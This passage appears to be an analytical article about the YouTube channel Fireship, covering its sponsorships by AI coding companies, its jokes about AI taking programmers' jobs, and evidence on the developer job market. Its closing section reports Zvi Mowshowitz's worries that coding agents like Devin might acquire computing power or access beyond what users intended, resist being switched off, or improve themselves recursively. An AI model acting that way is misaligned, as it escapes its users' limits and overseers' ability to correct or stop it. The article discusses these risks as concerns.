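| Blitzy | Code generation for large companies | 1 October 2025 |
| JetBrains | Junie, a coding agent | 7 October 2025 and 20 January 2026 |
| Traycer | Coordination of coding agents | 21 October 2025 |
| Sentry | AI review of code | 19 November 2025 |

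All but one of these videos came out after Fireship received investment from Electrify, which manages sponsorships for its channels. They also coincided with a boom in AI coding companies, so the timing does not show that Electrify caused the increase.

Sponsorship could soften criticism even if no advertiser asks for a change. A channel that expects Junie's maker to sponsor it again has a reason to avoid comparing coding agents harshly or convincing viewers that such tools are useless, since companies that sell them would then gain little from advertising there. The effect might appear only in what the narrator leaves out or which subjects the channel never covers.

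The sponsors of the main videos on coding tools give little support to this suspicion. Grammarly sponsored the vibe coding video, the careers charity 80,000 Hours sponsored the one on Copilot, and Brilliant sponsored those on Builder.ai and Kiro. PostHog, which sells product analytics software, sponsored the Cursor 2.0 video, so payment from Cursor for that video cannot explain the omissions Rowe found in it. Cursor also does not appear among the sponsors in LunarCrush's collection. A short video presenting five new features could easily have the same gaps without any sponsor.

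The channel has also been rude about AI in videos sponsored by AI coding companies. Fireship called OpenAI's video generator a "slop machine" in a video sponsored by Blitzy, and wrote in the description of one sponsored by Dreamflow that GPT-5's benchmarks "aren't adding up". Both sponsors tolerated jokes about other companies' products, which is easier than tolerating criticism of their own.

Some sponsors benefit from doubts about AI code. CodeRabbit offered in its advertisement to "catch all your AI slop code", a service that appeals most to people who expect AI to make mistakes. Brilliant similarly needs viewers to believe technical skills are still worth learning.

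The conflict of interest is clearest when a video is about a sponsor's product. In November 2025 Fireship tried to control Claude Code with a brain-reading headset made by Neurosity, and the video's description advertises Neurosity. The description of a July 2024 tutorial on running AI models with Nvidia's software begins with a link to try the product. Viewers should treat such videos partly as advertising. No unsponsored Fireship review of Junie, Warp, Blitzy or Traycer has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the narrator would have judged them differently without the money.

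## The joke that AI will take programmers' jobs, and the fear behind it

Before ChatGPT, Fireship presented programming as a way into a well-paid career. In January 2022 it published "How to Land a 100K/yr Tech Job", with advice for self-taught developers, and in August it published a guide to technical interviews. Some of the viewers who later heard its jokes about AI taking their jobs had probably come to the channel for help finding work.

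### How the joke works

An early version of the joke is "A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer", a short video published on 9 May 2023. A prompt engineer is paid to write instructions for AI models, and the video parodies those in which young tech workers show off their easy days. TopView's *A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer* outlines the plot, but the outline seems to be machine-written and calls Copilot "Captain", so some details may be wrong.

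The hero is Jeff, a 25-year-old in San Francisco who earns $369,000 a year. His tasks for the day include seven web apps, 22 JavaScript frameworks and the core of a new operating system. AI tools finish the first app in about four minutes, and Jeff bills the client $70,000. At lunch he looks down on a tent city of former software engineers and uses augmented-reality glasses to hide it. Then his company lays him off because AI can do his job too.

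The joke is aimed at programmers who feel safe because they have learned to use AI. Two years later, Fore reported in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (2025) that the job title of prompt engineer, once promoted as paying $200,000 with no coding required, was already obsolete. The short was right about that, although people can lose a job title and still find similar work.

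Fireship's March 2024 video about Devin, titled "AI just officially took our jobs… I hate you Devin", presents the job loss as something that has already happened. The word "our" includes the narrator among the victims, so the title also makes fun of the programmer who is afraid. The description of Fireship's May 2025 video on Google's developer conference (listed beside its *Microsoft Notepad.exe is Overpowered Now…*) addresses the viewer directly. It jokes about the end of the viewer's career as if it were another product update, promising news of "the next new coding agents to make you obsolete".

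Fireship also makes fun of the AI companies. In August 2025 it wrote that "Sama and the boys", meaning Sam Altman and OpenAI, were claiming "PhD-level" intelligence for GPT-5, and asked in the title whether the model could "win back programmers". This reverses the usual threat, since OpenAI needs programmers as customers. Fireship had also put "genius" in quotation marks in a title about OpenAI's o4 model, and had called the test results for Musk's Grok 4 "trust me bro" benchmarks.

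Fireship's October 2025 video "OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete" was about OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT into a platform for other companies' apps, though its title resembles the joke about jobs. A tech stack is the set of languages, databases and services behind an application. In the description, Fireship warned that developers could end up "completely locked into" the platform. The channel exaggerates in the same way about subjects other than AI, and in 2022 it called a plan for a decentralised web "The Web3 Killer". A title about lost jobs is therefore weak evidence that Delaney expects programmers to lose them. Fireship has also made the joke about its own trade. When OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2, Fireship asked whether video creators were "about to go the way of the dodo".

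The channel also covers the real job market. A January 2025 video on technology trends linked to a tracker of tech job listings. In a July 2025 video about Soham Parekh, who had secretly held several remote jobs at once, Fireship wrote that the programming job market had been "stuck in feast or famine for several years". According to LunarCrush, the description of "The unhinged world of tech in 2026", published on 14 January 2026, lists "Developer Job Market" as its first topic and "AI Bubble" as its second. The list doesn't include the narrator's conclusions about either.

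### Whether the fear is real

Programmers were worried about AI before Fireship made the 2023 short. In March of that year, just after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4, Josh Comeau, a web developer who sells programming courses, published a post to reassure people learning to code. Comeau recalled in *The Post-Developer Era* (2025) that the common view on Twitter was that within months, or a year or two at most, AI would end demand for human front-end developers, who build the parts of a website that visitors see. The short followed about two months after his 2023 post.

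Devin's launch revived the fear that AI would take programmers' jobs. LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* reported on 18 March 2024 that the launch had "spooked developers around the world". Humberto Cuadra, a senior software engineer, called Devin "awesome and frightening at the same time" and expected it to reduce demand for simple websites and applications. Others joked on social media about quitting and taking up their hobbies full-time. LeadDev also quoted sceptics, including Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, who expected such a system to go wrong regularly and doubted that a human engineer could always get the work back on track.

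Orosz wrote that Devin was "spreading a lot of fear about job security" even though few people could use it. He noted that the usually reserved Bloomberg had run the headline "Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them". Fireship's title was only slightly more extreme than this headline, which Bloomberg meant seriously.

These accounts show that the fear was real but not how many programmers shared it. Large surveys are of limited help. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell, based on the question-and-answer site's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people. Low trust doesn't show how worried programmers are about their jobs, because a developer who finds AI code unreliable has less reason to expect replacement but may still worry that a manager will believe the advertising.

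The World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) is more optimistic. Four in ten developers said in 2025 that AI had already expanded their career opportunities, and nearly seven in ten expected their role to change further in 2026. Neither figure measures fear of losing a job, since developers who expect change may welcome or dread it.

Surveys of this kind can also miss the people worst affected. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. People who have left the profession or never got into it are presumably less likely to answer. Comparisons over time are also difficult because, according to Our World in Data, Stack Overflow changed its questions in 2026 and stopped asking whether respondents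 were developers by profession.

Programmers also have different things to lose. Dash (2026), in *Coders after AI*, describes a large, quiet group who took up coding for a stable, well-paid career, and a smaller, more visible group who love it and often started as children. Much of the public discussion probably comes from the second group, and some of their distress has little to do with unemployment. In October 2026 Jeremy Scheff wrote an "obituary for programming" that mourned the pleasure of being paid to solve logic puzzles. Willison, who quotes it in *85 posts tagged "careers"* (2026), agreed that the loss was real for people who enjoyed that part of the work. Jokes about lost jobs are about the main worry of someone who learned to code to support a family, rather than this loss of enjoyment.

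People who have not yet found a first job have the most reason to worry. In July 2026, Comeau reported that a new course was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. One reason he gave was that many people wondered "whether developer jobs will even exist in a few months" and were reluctant to spend money on learning. The other was that AI models could now tutor them. Other course makers told him their revenue had fallen by half or more.

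Comeau sees the effect in his sales, but he cannot separate the two causes, and there may be others. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), the share of developers who had used eight or more resources to learn coding fell from about 49% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 and 7% in early 2026. The decline also appears among developers who do not use AI, so AI tutoring cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the decline may come from changes in the survey, since Stack Overflow had to adjust the 2024 answers to make them comparable.

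### Whether the joke adds to the fear

Judging by the timing, Fireship seems to have picked up the joke from a worry that was already widespread. The channel could still have made the worry worse. No known study has measured its effect on viewers, so the arguments for and against this rely on plausible assumptions about how people react to the videos.

The case for the joke is that it makes an alarming subject easier to face and teaches viewers to distrust hype. Programmers were making similar jokes after Devin's launch without prompting from a YouTube channel. A person who laughs at "I hate you Devin" is laughing with someone in the same position. Anyone who then watches a video usually learns how the product works, which can make it less frightening. The narrator may also tone down the title, as he did in the first DeepSeek video, and he assumed in his advice on vibe coding that viewers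 would keep programming.

Other comedians have used the same fear to mock management. In a satirical guide to surviving AI layoffs, posted on TikTok in May 2026, Mo Bitar advises employees to impress the chief executive with a fashionable automation technique that nobody understands. Such jokes let anxious workers laugh at someone other than themselves, as Fireship's jokes about OpenAI's claims do.

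The first objection to the joke is that YouTube shows a title to many more people than click on it, and those who scroll past do not hear the explanation. They also see the title among others with a similar message. After Devin's launch, Bombal's *AI just replaced us with Devin* appeared on another technology channel. In early 2025 viewers could find TheAIGRID's *Zuckerberg DROPS AI BOMBSHELL* (2025), whose title also includes "The End Of Software Engineers", and Economy Media's *Is This the end of Software Engineers?* (2025). Economy Media wrote in the description that the profession was changing rather than ending. A student who sees all these titles in one evening, and does not know Fireship's style, may conclude that everyone who understands programming agrees that AI will take programmers' jobs.

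By April 2025, there was enough anxiety for another programming channel to address it. The description of Web Dev Simplified's *The Truth About AI and Coding. Is Your Job Safe?* (2025) begins with the claim that there is "tons of fear around AI and programming", but does not blame other YouTube channels for it. Programmers were also hearing about layoffs, struggling to find work and reading AI companies' predictions, all of which probably affected them more than a joke did.

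The two arguments concern different people, so both may be right. The joke is most likely to reassure experienced programmers who watch the videos, and most likely to discourage beginners who see only the titles. Researchers could test this by showing people either the title alone or the whole video, and asking how worried they were about their careers before, just after and some weeks later. Fireship has not published the figures YouTube gives channel owners on how often it displays a title and people click, which would at least show how large the title-only audience is.

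### The joke and the job market

AI now writes far more code than it did when Devin appeared. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, so the figure does not mean that Claude had replaced 90% of them.

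Comeau had made the same distinction in 2025 about a report that AI wrote over a quarter of Google's code, noting that a developer still guided the AI, edited its output and combined it with other code. Some of the evidence in his post is now out of date, including Answer.AI's trial of Devin and his remark that he still wrote most of his code by hand. The distinction still holds because writing code is only part of a programmer's job.

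Suppose a team of ten spends 30% of its time writing code, and AI cuts that time to zero. Seven people could then do the team's old work, or all ten could do about 43% more. The outcome depends on how much more software the company wants and can sell. If reviewing the AI's code takes extra time, the saving is smaller.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a June 2026 essay, quoted by Willison, that the remaining work is hard to automate. People still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it, all of which require a deep understanding of the code and the business. The essay also cites layoff notices in New York, where employers have had to state since March 2025 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the AI box.

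This is good evidence against sudden mass replacement, but it has gaps. A company may not want to admit that AI was a reason for layoffs, and layoff notices don't count people the company never hired. Some employers do connect job cuts with AI. In May 2026 GitLab, which makes tools for software teams, announced job cuts as part of a reorganisation for what it called the "agentic era".

Beginners have had a harder time. Willison wrote in June 2026 that US students faced an "internship crisis" because companies had cut their hiring plans and teams had less capacity to coach interns. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in the latest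 year.

Enrolment reflects students' expectations as well as employers' hiring. A student may avoid computing because older friends cannot find work, because of frightening predictions, or both. Predictions can also affect hiring directly. Comeau argued in 2025 that some companies were recruiting fewer developers because they expected AI to make developers unnecessary soon, though he thought high interest rates and earlier layoffs were causes too. If he was right, programmers lost opportunities because employers believed a prediction, before AI could do the work. Fireship probably had little influence on those employers, since its audience is mostly programmers and students rather than the executives who set hiring budgets.

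Orosz pointed out that people have promised to make programmers unnecessary since the 1960s. COBOL, a language from 1959, was meant to let business staff write their own programs, but it created demand for COBOL programmers instead. Someone still had to write every COBOL instruction exactly, whereas a coding agent can start from a customer's complaint. Making programming easier can therefore increase demand for programmers, but it may not do so this time.

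The Devin title is still false if it means that AI has taken programmers' jobs in general. It is closer to true for people trying to enter the profession than it was in March 2024, but the evidence does not show how much of their difficulty comes from AI.

### What the joke leaves out

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed Devin in the same month as Fireship and said little about jobs in *On Devin* (Mowshowitz, 2024). He expected the agent to make coding skills more valuable until AI no longer needed a human coder. He agreed with a commenter that full automation of software engineering was at least three to five years away, but added that this was not very long. He also mistook Devin's SWE-bench score for a share of Upwork projects, which made the evidence about paid work look stronger than it was.

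Mowshowitz's most immediate concern was security. Devin could run commands and download code from the internet, so a mistake might expose a user's passwords, files or money. He suggested running it on a separate computer with no important credentials, but expected that many people wouldn't bother unless the safe setup was the default. He also worried that agents would carry out bad plans that a senior engineer would object to, and that they would produce code nobody could maintain.

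Mowshowitz's larger fear was losing control of more capable agents. Devin's developers built it to find ways around obstacles. If a future version needed more computing power or access to finish a task, it might try to get them in ways its user had not intended, or resist being switched off. He also expected that agents would eventually be able to build better agents, which could then build even better ones. He called this recursive self-improvement and thought it could end in human extinction. He stressed that he did not fear any of this from Devin as it was then, and did not expect the first Devin to build a second by itself.

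The joke about jobs assumes that the agent works well and does what its employer wants. Mowshowitz was asking what happens if it does not, or if it becomes too capable to supervise. The question about self-improvement has become more practical since then. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Anthropic Institute used Anthropic's internal figures to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development. The post treats the speed as less important than the risk that errors pass from one generation of AI to the next.

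Fireship has touched on some of these subjects, usually as comedy. A video description from April 2023 links to an earlier video labelled "Elon want's GPT-5 stopped", apparently about the open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful models. In October 2024 the channel used the title "Claude has taken control of my computer" for a video about a feature that lets Anthropic's model operate a computer as a person would. In June 2025 it wrote that Google's new coding tool allowed programmers "to hand total control of your machine over to AI". The descriptions LunarCrush has collected do not mention AI improving itself, and without transcripts it is unclear whether the narrator ever discussed the danger seriously.
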